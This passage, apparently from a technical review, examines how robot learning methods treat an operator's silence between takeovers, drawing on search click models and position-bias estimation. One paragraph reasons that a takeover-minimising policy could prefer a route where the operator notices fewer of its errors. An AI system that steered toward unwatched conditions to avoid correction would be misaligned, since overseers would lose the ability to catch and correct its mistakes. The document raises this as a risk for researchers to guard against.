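RLIF's lead over HG-DAgger was largest with weak experts, whose poor corrections HG-DAgger copied. With the strongest expert on the walking task, HG-DAgger scored 113 and RLIF 109. Much of RLIF's gain therefore seems to come from not imitating weak experts, and the experiment doesn't isolate the value of silent steps. RLIF did worse when takeovers were timed randomly, which shows that it depends heavily on when the operator takes over.

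On a real arm with a human supervisor, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in every test after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

The simulated experts were more dependable than a person is likely to be. In the main experiments, they took over with a probability of about 95% whenever the robot's action was clearly worse than their own, at any stage of the task. The operator in the invented log is much more likely to catch an error during insertion than during transport.

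If an operator notices errors more often in some situations than in others, RLIF could learn the worse behaviour. Suppose a robot can carry a part by two routes. On the back route it makes an error in 20% of runs, but the operator notices only 30% of those errors, so takeovers occur in 6% of runs. On the front route it makes an error in 10% of runs and the operator notices 90% of those errors, so takeovers occur in 9% of runs. A policy that minimises takeovers will take the back route, even though the robot makes errors there twice as often. This is an inference from the reward rule, and Luo and colleagues' experiments don't test it.

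### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods leave silent steps unlabelled. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) train a score towards +1 for the human's actions and −1 for the robot actions that the human overrode. The target for a silent step is the best score available in the next situation, slightly discounted. Even a step that leads into a takeover can therefore score well, because the human's correction provides a good action there.

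Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot this way, each in under 15 minutes. They criticise EIL because someone has to tune the point at which silent steps count as bad, and because copying unreliable robot actions can compound errors. They still regard actions the human didn't interrupt as compatible with what the human wants, but they don't train the robot to copy those actions.

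*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) leaves silent steps out of the training loss and is designed to learn more from each takeover. The system predicts where the robot's current action would lead and shows the path to the operator. If the operator takes over, the system assumes that the human's action would also have been better than the robot's in the next few predicted situations.

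With real people supervising a simulated car, the method succeeded on 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps. Two competing methods, IWR and EIL, reached 23% and 1%, although Cai and colleagues ran both themselves. In a separate test with a neural network as supervisor, copying only the takeover actions gave 42% success. Adding the predicted preferences raised this to 81% without treating silence as approval.

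A larger change has come with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) introduced RECAP, a training method that combines demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own runs with reward feedback. According to *ExToken* (2026), RECAP first learns to predict how well a run will go from each situation, then uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than expected. The policy then learns from the actions together with a marker showing whether each action's advantage was high or low.

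*Meituan-Robotics-0* describes a version of RECAP that converts the outcome of each run into rewards for individual steps and uses them to estimate advantages. The robot's own steps therefore get their labels from task results rather than from the operator's silence. Human-controlled steps are always labelled "good". When the robot is operating, the model gives more weight to movements it associates with that label.

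Recent practice varies, however. The same project also trained an HG-DAgger version that kept only the human corrections from successful runs, and the DeMaVLA clothes-folding project also records only corrections. Physical Intelligence reports that RECAP more than doubled the rate at which robots completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failure rate. Those results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much using outcomes instead of silence contributed.

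Outcome labels don't depend on whether the operator was watching, but they can miss errors that don't affect the outcome. If the robot in the invented log swings a part too close to a shelf but delivers it safely, the run counts as a success. A run can also succeed because the operator rescued it, and the robot's earlier steps may then receive credit they don't deserve. Someone using outcome labels on supervised runs would need to check for both problems.

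### Low confidence in recommender systems

Recommender engineers faced the same choice between discarding unclicked items and learning from them. One early approach treated every item a user had not chosen as a rejection. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) kept these negative labels but gave them low confidence.

"Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets" uses records of television viewing. Let r be the amount of a programme that a user watched, where 1 means the whole programme once. The preference label p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the confidence in that label is c = 1 + αr. With α = 40, which worked well in the paper's experiments, a programme watched once in full has a confidence of 41 and an unwatched programme has a confidence of 1.

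The model gives each user u a list of numbers x_u and each programme i a list of numbers y_i. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the predicted preference, x_u · y_i. Training minimises the following sum over all pairs of users and programmes:

Σ c_ui (p_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ(Σ ‖x_u‖² + Σ ‖y_i‖²)

The λ term penalises large numbers to keep the model from fitting the viewing records too closely. The method is called matrix factorisation because the short lists together approximate a very large table of users and programmes. The confidence weights keep the huge number of unwatched programmes from outweighing the few that people watched.

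IWR and Sirius give silent steps low weight for a similar reason, though this is an inference from comparing the methods. They also share a limitation with Hu, Koren and Volinsky's method, which gave the same confidence to a programme that a viewer had rejected and one the viewer had never heard of. IWR gives every silent step the same weight whether or not the operator was watching, and Sirius does the same for silent steps outside the short period before a takeover.

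The 28 missed errors in the invented log's routine transport show what a low weight can and can't do. Suppose that all 40 bad transport windows come from one bend in the route, where the robot always swings 10 mm too wide. The operator misses 28 of these swings and corrects 12, each time showing the right path through the bend. A policy trained to minimise squared error will learn the weighted average of the two paths. If each silent window has weight w and each takeover has weight 1, the remaining error is:

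10 mm × 28w / (28w + 12)

With equal weights, the policy still swings 7 mm too wide. IWR would give the log's 934 silent windows the same total weight as its 66 takeovers, so each silent window would have about 0.07 times the weight of a takeover. This would cut the error to about 1.4 mm. Ten times as much data collected under the same conditions would contain 280 missed swings and 120 corrected ones, and the error would still be about 1.4 mm.

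Giving silent windows a low weight helps least where the operator never looks. If the operator had never looked at the bend, there would be 40 silent windows and no corrections, and the policy would learn the full 10 mm error at any weight above zero, because reducing the weight of every example equally doesn't change their average.

A single weight also can't give the right error rate in both phases. If an engineer counts takeovers as bad and silent windows as good, each silent window needs a weight of about 0.29 to give the true error rate of 5% in transport, and about 0.86 to give the true rate of 30% in insertion. Using the transport weight in both phases would raise the estimated insertion error rate to 56%. The right weight depends on how often the operator notices errors in each phase, which the log doesn't record.

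## Modelling when a user clicks and when an operator takes over

Search logs have the same gap, because they record what users click but not what they look at. Search engineers fill it with a click model, a probabilistic model of how users look at results, judge them and click. They can use it to estimate how likely a user is to have seen an unclicked result and how likely the user would have been to like it. An intervention model is a similar model of how an operator comes to take over a robot. Several have appeared since 2025.

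### Looking and judging as separate chances

The position-based model multiplies two chances:

P(click) = θ × a

Here θ is the chance that a user looks at a given position in the list, whatever result is there. The other factor, a, is the result's attractiveness, which is the chance that a user who looks at it will click.

Suppose that θ is 0.5 and a is 0.4. In 100 searches, 50 users look at the result and 20 of them click. Of the 80 who don't click, 30 looked and weren't attracted. The other 50 never looked, and 20 of them would have clicked if they had. After a missing click, the chance that the user looked is therefore 30/80, or 37.5%, and the chance that the result would have attracted them is 20/80, or 25%. In general:

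- chance that the user looked, given no click: θ(1 − a)/(1 − θa)
- chance that the result was attractive, given no click: a(1 − θ)/(1 − θa)

The missing click lowers the estimate of attractiveness from 40% to 25%. The estimate would fall to zero if everyone looked at that position and stay at 40% if nobody did.

*CLAX* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) explains how to estimate both chances from a log using expectation-maximisation. The method starts from a guess, uses it to fill in what the log doesn't record, re-estimates the chances from the completed log, and repeats. Suppose the result above got 10 clicks in 100 searches. Each click counts as one case of attraction and each of the 90 searches without a click counts as a quarter of a case, so the new estimate of a is (10 + 22.5)/100, or 0.325. With θ held at 0.5, further rounds bring the estimate down to 0.2, which matches the observed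 click rate of 10% because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

A θ of 0.2 and an a of 0.5 would match it equally well. Chapelle and Zhang (2009) point out in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* that the problem has no definite solution unless the same result has appeared at different positions. Search engines usually meet this condition because their rankings keep changing.

Chapelle and Zhang also warn against using the average click rate at each position to measure how often users look there. Better results tend to appear higher up, so this rate reflects both attention and quality. A robot engineer who used takeover rates to measure attention would make the same mistake. In the invented log, takeovers are eighteen times as common during insertion as during transport, but the operator watches insertion only three times as much.

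The position-based formulas fit that log if phase replaces position and "bad" replaces "attractive". In transport, θ is 0.3 and 5% of windows are bad, so the formulas give a 29% chance that the operator watched a silent window and a 3.6% chance that the window was bad. These match the log, in which the operator watched 228 of the 788 silent windows and 28 of those 788 were bad. The engineer could calculate both chances without seeing the hidden columns, but would need another source to learn that the operator watches 30% of the time.

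### Reading the list from top to bottom

In the position-based model, whether a user looks at the third result has nothing to do with the first two. The cascade model makes it depend on them entirely. The user starts at the top, considers each result in turn, clicks on the first attractive one and leaves. If r is the chance that a result attracts the user, then:

P(click on result i) = rᵢ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rᵢ₋₁)

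A click on the third result therefore requires the user to have seen and rejected the first two.

*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell et al., 2008) tested four explanations of position bias by altering the rankings of a major search engine and recording how the clicks changed. The cascade model best explained the bias at the top positions. Simple models in which attention declines down the list, or some users click the first result indiscriminately, did not explain the data well.

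The model allows only one click and assumes that users never skip a result. The eye-tracking study by Joachims and colleagues suggests that they sometimes do. Later models relax this assumption. *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) explains that in the user browsing model, someone who passes over one result need not examine the next. The chance that a user examines a result depends on its position and on the position of the user's previous click.

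### Stopping when satisfied

Chapelle and Zhang's dynamic Bayesian network model keeps the top-to-bottom order but allows several clicks. It separates a result's attractiveness on the search page from how satisfying the page behind it turns out to be. At each result:

1. The user, having reached the result, clicks with probability a.
2. After a click, the page satisfies the user with probability s, and a satisfied user stops.
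3. A user who didn't click, or who clicked and wasn't satisfied, goes on to the next result with probability q and gives up otherwise.

The relevance of a result is a × s, the chance that a user who sees it ends up satisfied.

Chapelle and Zhang tested the model on 58 million search sessions from the United Kingdom. For each web address that had appeared both at the top of the results and lower down, they set aside the sessions with it at the top and used the rest to predict its click rate there. Their model made smaller errors than the position-based and cascade models, and it did best with q set to 0.9.

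The query "myspace" shows where position-based models go wrong. The search engine normally listed the social network's British address first. When the general address came second, only 11% of users clicked on it, but when it came first, 97% did. A position-based model predicted 21% for first place, because moving up from second roughly doubles the click rate on average. Chapelle and Zhang's model predicted 95%, because it accounted for the British address above, where most users found what they needed.

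The satisfaction term was harder to justify. Ranking by a × s was only 0.5% better than ranking by a alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The improvement grew to 1.2% after Chapelle and Zhang added clicks elsewhere on the page, such as on the next-page link. Those clicks gave the model some evidence that the user was still dissatisfied.

### The same missing clicks under three models

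Suppose a page shows a user three results, and the user clicks only on the second. Each result has an attractiveness of 0.4. In the position-based model, the user's chances of looking at the three positions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. In the dynamic Bayesian network model, q is 0.9 and the second result satisfies 80% of the users who click on it. All these figures are invented.

| Model | First result: seen | First result: attractive | Third result: seen | Third result: attractive |
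|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 84% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| Cascade | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 100% | 0% | 12% | 35% |

In the cascade model, the user certainly rejected the first result and never saw the third, so the missing click on the third result does not affect its estimated attractiveness. In the dynamic Bayesian network model, the user may have kept reading, with a probability that depends on how often the second result satisfies people who click on it. If it satisfied only 20% of them, the chance that the user saw the third result would rise from 12% to 61%, and the third result's estimated attractiveness would fall to 16%.

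A page with no clicks is closer to a robot run with no takeovers. Under the cascade model, the user saw all three results and rejected them all. Under the dynamic Bayesian network model, there is a 65% chance that the user got as far as the third result. Good abandonment is still misclassified, because in this model a user can be satisfied only after clicking. Chapelle and Zhang left that case to future work.

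These models are still in use. Hager and colleagues trained and evaluated several of them on over a billion sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu, in about two hours on a single graphics processor. The models that predicted clicks best did not always rank documents best. Intervention models call for similar caution, because a model that predicts takeovers well may still be wrong about how good the robot's actions were while the operator stayed silent.

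### Acting when the robot seems likely to do worse

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model an operator who has to decide whether to take over before seeing the robot's next move. The operator compares the action they would take themselves with what they expect the robot to do, and takes over if their own action seems better by enough to justify the effort. For an operator who would take action a in situation s, the rule is:

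P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

A higher Q means a better action, unlike in EIL. The middle term is the average Q of the actions that the operator expects from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. It gives 50% when the advantage of the operator's action equals c, 84% when it exceeds c by 1 and 16% when it falls short by 1. Statisticians call this a probit rule.

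Nobody needs to supply Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q, so they choose better actions more often. A neural network can learn these probabilities, and the differences between their logarithms equal the differences in Q. MILE trains a policy network, which stands in for the operator's own choices, together with a mental model network, which represents what the operator expects of the robot.

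For tasks with continuous movements, half of the training loss measures how well the networks predict whether a takeover occurs at each step, and the other half measures how well the policy matches the operator's actions during takeovers. Silent steps affect the policy only through the prediction of takeovers. A silent step is evidence that the operator's own action was not much better than the action they expected from the robot. The policy doesn't have to copy the robot's action at that step, whereas in IWR and Sirius it does.

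Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE in four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After one round of data collection, it did best or tied for best in all four. In a longer test on the drawer and peg tasks, with one new run per round, it matched the simulated expert's success rate within ten rounds. However, the simulated humans decided when to intervene by the same rule that MILE uses to model them, so these results show that MILE can learn from people who follow that rule, but not that real people follow it.

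A test on a real robot arm avoided that circularity. A person supervised it as it put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius improved little.

In a separate study with the same task, 10 participants supervised the robot and were in control about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network without the probit rule or a baseline that always predicted silence. The participants had first watched three runs of the initial policy, so their expectations of the robot were probably more accurate than a newcomer's.

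Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their rule considers only the current situation, so it can't represent an operator who waits to see whether the robot recovers. They also start from the premise that an operator who chooses not to intervene found the robot's actions good enough. MILE lets silence signal approval to varying degrees, but it still assumes that the operator chose to stay silent.

### Acting when progress stalls

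In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined whether people respond to the quality of the robot's current action. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and used it to estimate how good each situation and action was.

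The first measure tested, the ratio of the value of the robot's action to the value of the best action in the same situation, was almost the same whether or not the participant had taken over. The robot's recent progress separated the two cases much better. The value of the situation had typically levelled off or fallen in the steps before a takeover, so people seemed to react to a robot that had stopped making progress rather than to a single poor movement.

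The study's procedure may have contributed to this result. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. If participants were told to use those criteria, their interventions may partly reflect the instructions.

The corrections also fit poorly with the idea that people act when they can do better. By the reference estimate, the share of corrections in which the human's action was better than the robot's ranged from 51.8% to 69.9% across the eight participants. About 30% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from its goal. The participants may have believed their actions were better, which is all MILE's rule requires. But a learner that treats every takeover as proof that the human's action was better would often be wrong.

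Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a simple rule. Let V be the value of a situation and k the number of steps over which the operator judges progress:

- if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, the operator takes over with probability α
- otherwise, the operator takes over with probability β

They chose k and the threshold δ by trying many combinations on the human data, and set α and β from how often people had intervened. They compared this rule on held-out data with one based on the quality of the current action and with random guesses made at the human rate of intervention.

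| Rule | Share of predicted takeovers that were real | Share of real takeovers that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random guesses | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress rule is the best of the three but still a weak predictor. The person was not intervening at 82.5% of the steps where it predicted a takeover. A single silent step while the robot is stuck is therefore normal, and is weak evidence of approval.

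The researchers designed the rule mainly to replace real people when testing learning methods in simulation. To test this, they had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks, ranked the methods by final success rate, and then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking as the real people, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two rules agreed less well. Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck, but it covers only two tasks and doesn't show that the success rates matched.

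Luo and colleagues tested RLIF mostly with simulated experts who reacted to the quality of the current action. With the four real supervisors, RLIF failed to learn within the limits of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. Those limits were short, so the failure doesn't show that RLIF can't learn from people, but simulated experts of this kind may have made it seem to learn faster than it does.

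### Asking operators how late they were

A person who responds to stalled progress always intervenes some time after the trouble began. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models the length of that delay. In its model, the operator adds up the robot's errors over the last w steps and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher for a distracted or trusting operator than for an attentive one.

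Suppose a robot goes off course in the fourth second of a run and adds one unit of error every second from then on. An operator who considers the last five seconds takes over in the fifth second with a threshold of 1 and in the seventh with a threshold of 3. A single large error can trigger an immediate takeover under either threshold.

The threshold is invisible in the log, so Zhu and colleagues asked for it. After an intervention, the operator chose one of four levels:

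1. The robot had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to fail.
4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it.

The answers don't need to come immediately, and the researchers suggest that operators could give them after all the data have been collected.

Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), uses these levels to compare short stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover must have contained more error than a silent stretch with the same or a lower threshold. LfDI doesn't compare it with a silent stretch whose threshold was higher, because a more tolerant operator could have let a worse stretch pass. From these comparisons, LfDI learns a cost for each action and trains the policy to avoid high-cost actions. Silence therefore sets an upper limit on the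 error, and the limit is higher for an inattentive operator. EIL also stops adjusting silent actions once they are good enough, but it uses the same limit for every operator.

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervisors in simulated driving. On a four-lane motorway, cars trained with LfDI drove 928 units of distance on average, and 34% of their drives ended in a crash or off the road. Cars trained with HG-DAgger averaged 510 units, and 85% of their drives ended that way. Cars trained with EIL averaged only 130 units and crashed or left the road on every drive, even though the researchers had excluded the last 30 steps before each takeover from EIL's "good" examples. They attribute EIL's poor results to its assumption that driving without an intervention is safe, which fails when supervisors intervene late.

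Part of LfDI's lead came from additional drives without a supervisor, in which it also learned from crashes. Without these drives, it reached a distance of 833 units, and 50% of its drives ended badly. The operators' answers also contributed, since the distance fell to 706 units when the researchers replaced them with the threshold they had told each operator to aim for. LfDI's advantage was smaller at a roundabout, where it completed 72% of the drives, compared with 61% for each of the other two methods. At an intersection, all three methods completed about half of the drives.

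Delay also harms methods that discard silent steps. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on a simulated walking humanoid, using an artificial expert to control the delay exactly. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. The robot learns less about avoiding trouble when corrections come later.

### What carries over from clicks to takeovers

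Separating looking from judging carries over well. A takeover requires an operator who is watching and who, having seen what the robot is doing, decides to act:

P(takeover) = θ × g

Here θ is the chance that the operator is watching, and g is the chance that a watching operator takes over. MILE's probit rule, the progress rule or the accumulated error rule could each be used to calculate g. No published study has tested this combination on a robot, so it remains an inference from the two literatures.

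None of the three intervention models has a separate θ. MILE includes an effort cost, but its operator always makes the comparison. The progress rule could allow for some inattention by lowering α, but α is the same throughout the task. Zhu and colleagues treat distraction as a higher threshold. The probabilities of silence that Loftin and colleagues assigned to their dog trainers also don't distinguish a trainer who looked away from one who chose to do nothing. A model with a separate term for watching may exist elsewhere in the robotics literature.

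An effort cost can't replace θ, because it has the wrong effect on large errors. Suppose that c is 1 and that the operator's own action is better than the robot's by 2. An operator who is watching takes over 84% of the time. If the operator watches only 30% of the time, the takeover rate is 25%. A model without θ can match this rate by raising c to about 2.7. Now suppose that the robot makes a worse error, with a gap of 5. The refitted model predicts a takeover 99% of the time, but the true rate is 30%, because operators don't react to errors they don't see. Under the refitted model, silence after this error would be near-proof that the error wasn't serious, although silence follows 70% of such errors. A higher threshold for accumulated error has the same weakness, because it also implies that a distracted operator will notice any error that is bad enough.

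In the cascade model, a click on the third result suggests that the user saw the first two and passed them over. This main inference does not carry over to robot takeovers, because a takeover in the seventh second doesn't show that the operator watched the first six and approved of them. They may have been looking elsewhere until a noise alerted them, or they may have seen an error in the fourth second and waited. Search results also stay the same while the user reads, whereas a robot's error in the fourth second may cause its trouble in the seventh. The simplified form of Chapelle and Zhang's model, with q set to 1, would be most wrong about the steps just before a takeover, since it counts everything above the last click as seen.

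Silence in the steps just after a takeover may be a more reliable sign of approval. An operator who has just handed back control is probably still watching. Their attention may then fade as the robot's behaviour becomes predictable again, as some participants in the *Attune* study noticed in themselves. The user browsing model can represent this because it makes the chance that a user looks at a result depend on the position of the last click. On a robot, θ could similarly depend on the phase of the task and the time since the last takeover. This too is an untested inference, and a tired operator might look away as soon as the robot is back in control.

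Adding θ to the formula doesn't reveal its value. A takeover rate of 25% after a certain error could come from an operator who watches 30% of the time and nearly always takes over when watching, or from one who always watches but seldom takes over. Search engineers can separate the two factors by showing the same result at different positions, but a robot's log has no comparable variation unless someone deliberately introduces it.

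## Estimating how often a bad step would have been noticed

Search engineers have several ways to get the variation they need to measure attention. A robot engineer can't move a step to a part of the task that the operator watches more closely, but can measure the detection rate in other ways.

### Shuffling and swapping results

In search, the propensity is the chance that a user looks at a given position. The most direct way to estimate it is to shuffle the top results at random. Every position then holds results of the same average quality, so differences in click rates reflect how often people look at each position.

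Shuffling makes the search engine worse while the experiment runs. In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) measured how much worse it made an email search and a file-storage search. They scored each click as one divided by its position, so a click on the third result scored 1/3. Shuffling the top three email results cut the average score by 14%, and shuffling the top five file results cut it by 31%.

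Swapping two results does less damage. Suppose that an engine swaps its first and fourth results in a random half of 2,000 searches. In the 1,000 searches without a swap, users click on the top-ranked result 300 times. In the other 1,000, the engine shows its top-ranked result in fourth place, and users click on it 90 times. The swaps are random, so these results are equally relevant on average in both groups. If p₁ and p₄ are the chances that a user looks at the first and fourth positions, then:

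p₄ / p₁ = (90/1,000) / (300/1,000) = 0.3

Users therefore look at the fourth position 30% as often as the first. The experiment doesn't measure how often they look at the first, but this doesn't matter for ranking, because multiplying every propensity by the same number leaves the order of the results unchanged.

For their 2016 work on biased feedback, Joachims and colleagues ran such an experiment for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles. They swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions, then smoothed the propensity estimates using the ordinary click rates. The lowest propensity was about 12% of the propensity for first place.

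Wang and colleagues swapped only neighbouring results, estimated how often users look at each position relative to the one above it, and multiplied these ratios. If users look at the second position 60% as often as the first, and at the third 70% as often as the second, they look at the third 42% as often as the first. The estimates agreed well with those from full shuffles. Swapping the first two results still cut the score by 7% in email search and 12% in file search, but swaps further down had no statistically significant effect.

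### Using past rankings as experiments

Engineers often change the positions of search results for reasons other than measuring attention. When they update the ranking system or run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions, one version may put a result second and another may put it fifth. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) uses these differences in place of deliberate swaps and calls the method intervention harvesting.

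The method only needs data on where each ranking system would have put the result, so the same search doesn't have to occur twice. However, the choice of system can't have depended on the search. An A/B test meets this condition by design. Comparing last month's system with this month's is riskier, because people may have started searching for different things. The method adjusts the click counts if one system handled more searches than another.

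A test of the method used the full-text search engine of arXiv, an online collection of scientific papers. About half of some 53,000 searches went to an experiment that deliberately swapped results, and the rest went to one of three ranking systems, chosen at random. Most of the method's estimates fell within the swap experiment's margin of error, and their own margins were narrower. The three systems placed only 7% of documents at the same rank, so nearly every document supplied some evidence.

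They then tried it on Google Drive, where two ranking systems gave identical top-five lists for 75% of searches. Those searches contributed nothing, because the method gets data only where the lists differ. But with nearly 878,000 searches in total, the estimates still came close to those from a swap experiment run at another time.

Two related papers suggest how the idea might suit a robot log. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) simplifies the calculation for cases where clicks are rare, as takeovers often are. Suppose a result appears once in first place and once in fourth, and gets a single click. The result's relevance cancels out, so the chance that the click came in fourth place is roughly p₄/(p₁ + p₄), or 23% with the ratio of 0.3 from the swap example. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018)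 extends harvesting to users whose attention depends on the context of the search as well as the position. An operator's attention might similarly depend on the time of day and the phase of the task.

### Estimating attention and relevance together

Swaps and harvesting do not require a model of relevance, but other methods estimate both relevance and attention from the same clicks. Wang and colleagues needed such a method because people searching their own email rarely repeat the same search for the same message. Ordinary expectation-maximisation estimates the relevance of each result separately, so it has too little data in this setting.

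Regression-based expectation-maximisation keeps the usual cycle but predicts relevance from features of the search and the result. *Position Bias Estimation with Item Embedding for Sparse Dataset* (2023) describes how each round re-estimates the attention at a position by averaging over everything shown there. A click counts as one look, and a missing click counts as the probability that the user looked at the result. The method then trains the model that predicts relevance.

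In the earlier example of the position-based model, a missing click left a 37.5% chance that the user had looked. If 100 such results at one position got 10 clicks, the new attention estimate would be (10 + 90 × 0.375)/100, or about 44%.

Wang and colleagues reported surprisingly good results without randomisation. On the Google Drive data, however, Agarwal and colleagues found that the estimates from Wang's method were far from those of the swap experiment, though better than treating raw click rates as attention. They point out that an inaccurate relevance model distorts the attention estimates, and that building an accurate one is as hard as the original ranking problem.

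In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018) noticed that an engineer who knows either how often people look at each position or how relevant each result is can correct the clicks to learn the other. Their dual learning algorithm learns both at once. It trains the ranking model by giving more weight to clicks at positions that people seldom look at, and the attention model by giving more weight to clicks on results that seemed unlikely to be relevant. Each model's estimates are used to correct the clicks that train the other, and both models improve over many rounds.

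In simulation, the algorithm and a ranker corrected with a randomised experiment both scored 0.447 on a measure that rewards placing relevant results near the top. A ranker without correction scored 0.431, and one trained on human relevance judgments scored 0.449. On about 3.3 million real search sessions, the algorithm scored 0.582 in a test on 100 queries, while the better of two click models scored 0.521.

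It also adapted when the simulated users changed their habits. Estimates from an earlier randomised experiment became outdated, and when users spread their attention more evenly, correcting with the old estimates was worse than not correcting at all. An operator's habits could also change, for instance as they get used to a robot, so a detection rate measured once may not stay accurate.

The algorithm's weakness is that an error in one model carries over to the other. Suppose first-place results are three times as relevant as fourth-place ones, but the ranking model estimates that they are only twice as relevant. To compensate, the attention model overestimates attention to first place relative to fourth by half. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking*, argue that such overestimation is common when a good ranking system produced the log.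 A good system puts relevant results at the top, and joint learning attributes some of the effect of their relevance to attention.

A joint model of a robot log could go wrong in the same way. Robots may err most during delicate work, which is also when operators watch most closely. The model might attribute too much of the high takeover rate during this work to close attention and too little to the robot's errors. This is an inference from the findings on search systems, and no robot experiment has tested it.

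### When a result never moves

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) examines when joint estimation can work in two-tower models, which are popular in industry. One part of the model, or tower, scores a result's relevance. The other scores the effect of its position and sometimes of other factors, such as the user's device. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a click probability. After training, the search engine uses only the relevance tower.

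Because the model uses only the sum, adding 1 to a position's score and subtracting 1 from the relevance of everything shown there leaves every predicted click unchanged. If each result has appeared in only one position, we can make this change separately for every position. Infinitely many combinations of attention and relevance then fit the data equally well. This is a failure of identifiability, and collecting more clicks of the same kind doesn't fix it.

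Chapelle and Zhang pointed out that the position-based model fails in the same way. Preventing this doesn't require every result to change position. If one result has appeared in both first and second place, and another in both second and third, they link the three positions, so an engineer can compare attention across them. But if no result has ever moved between the top three positions and the fourth or fifth, the engineer can't compare attention between the two groups. Hager and colleagues credit this condition to earlier work and apply it to two-tower models.

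They also proved that similar results can sometimes stand in for the same result. Two positions are approximately linked if results with nearly the same features appear in them and the relevance model can't give nearly identical results very different scores. Linking positions becomes harder as engineers describe results in more detail, because fewer results are then alike, and as they add factors that affect attention. With five positions, three types of content and two types of device, the log has to link 30 separate conditions.

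Simulations with a million search sessions confirmed both results. When the model learned a separate relevance score for every result and the ranking never changed, it failed to recover how much attention users gave each position. Randomly reordering the results fixed this at every level tested. A model that predicted relevance from features succeeded even without reordering, but only because it had the right form and the features it needed.

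When the researchers gave the model the wrong form or withheld some features, its attention estimates were wrong even on fully random rankings, and got worse as the rankings became less random. Giving rare placements more weight reduced the extra error, but couldn't help when results never changed position. The logging policy, which is the system that was running when the log was collected, can therefore amplify the errors of a model that describes users incorrectly, though it does no harm to an identifiable model that describes them correctly.

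### What a robot log can reveal by itself

In a robot log, the phase of the task corresponds to position in a list of results. A transport movement that never occurs during insertion is like a search result that always appears at the same position. So for the invented log, no amount of extra data of the same kind would show whether transport has few takeovers because the robot does well or because the operator isn't watching.

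We could compare detection rates between phases by looking at similar movements in each. Suppose the robot sometimes adjusts its grip, and the invented log contains 100 windows of this in each phase. The robot makes an error in 10% of the windows in each phase. The operator takes over in 3 windows during transport and 9 during insertion, so the detection rate in transport is a third of the rate in insertion.

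Insertion had 54 takeovers, 4.5 times as many as transport's 12. The engineer divides 4.5 by three, the ratio of the detection rates, and finds that insertion had 1.5 times as many bad windows, which matches the true totals of 60 and 40. The engineer still doesn't know the actual numbers but can work out a minimum. The detection rate in insertion can't exceed 100%, so the rate in transport can't exceed a third, and 12 takeovers imply at least 36 bad transport windows.

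This comparison assumes that adjusting the grip goes wrong equally often in both phases and that a watching operator is equally willing to intervene in each. Both assumptions could be wrong. A part that sits badly in the gripper may matter little during transport but ruin the insertion, so an operator who ignores the fault during transport might correct it during insertion.

The missing scale matters more for robots than for search. A search engine only has to put results in the right order, but an engineer deciding whether to trust an operator's silence needs to know how many errors drew no response. Relative detection rates don't give that number, so the engineer has to measure at least one rate directly.

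### Varying or recording attention

An engineer can change how closely operators watch without changing the robot. For instance, a company could randomly assign operators to supervise either one robot or four on each shift. If the robots run the same policy on the same tasks, a difference in takeover rates comes from the operators. Randomly assigning different operators to the same work would show how their detection rates compare. Existing staff rotas might supply some of this evidence, as old rankings do in search, but not if managers gave the hardest jobs to the most careful operators. These designs are inferred from the search methods, and no published robot study is known to have used them to decide how strongly silence should count as approval.

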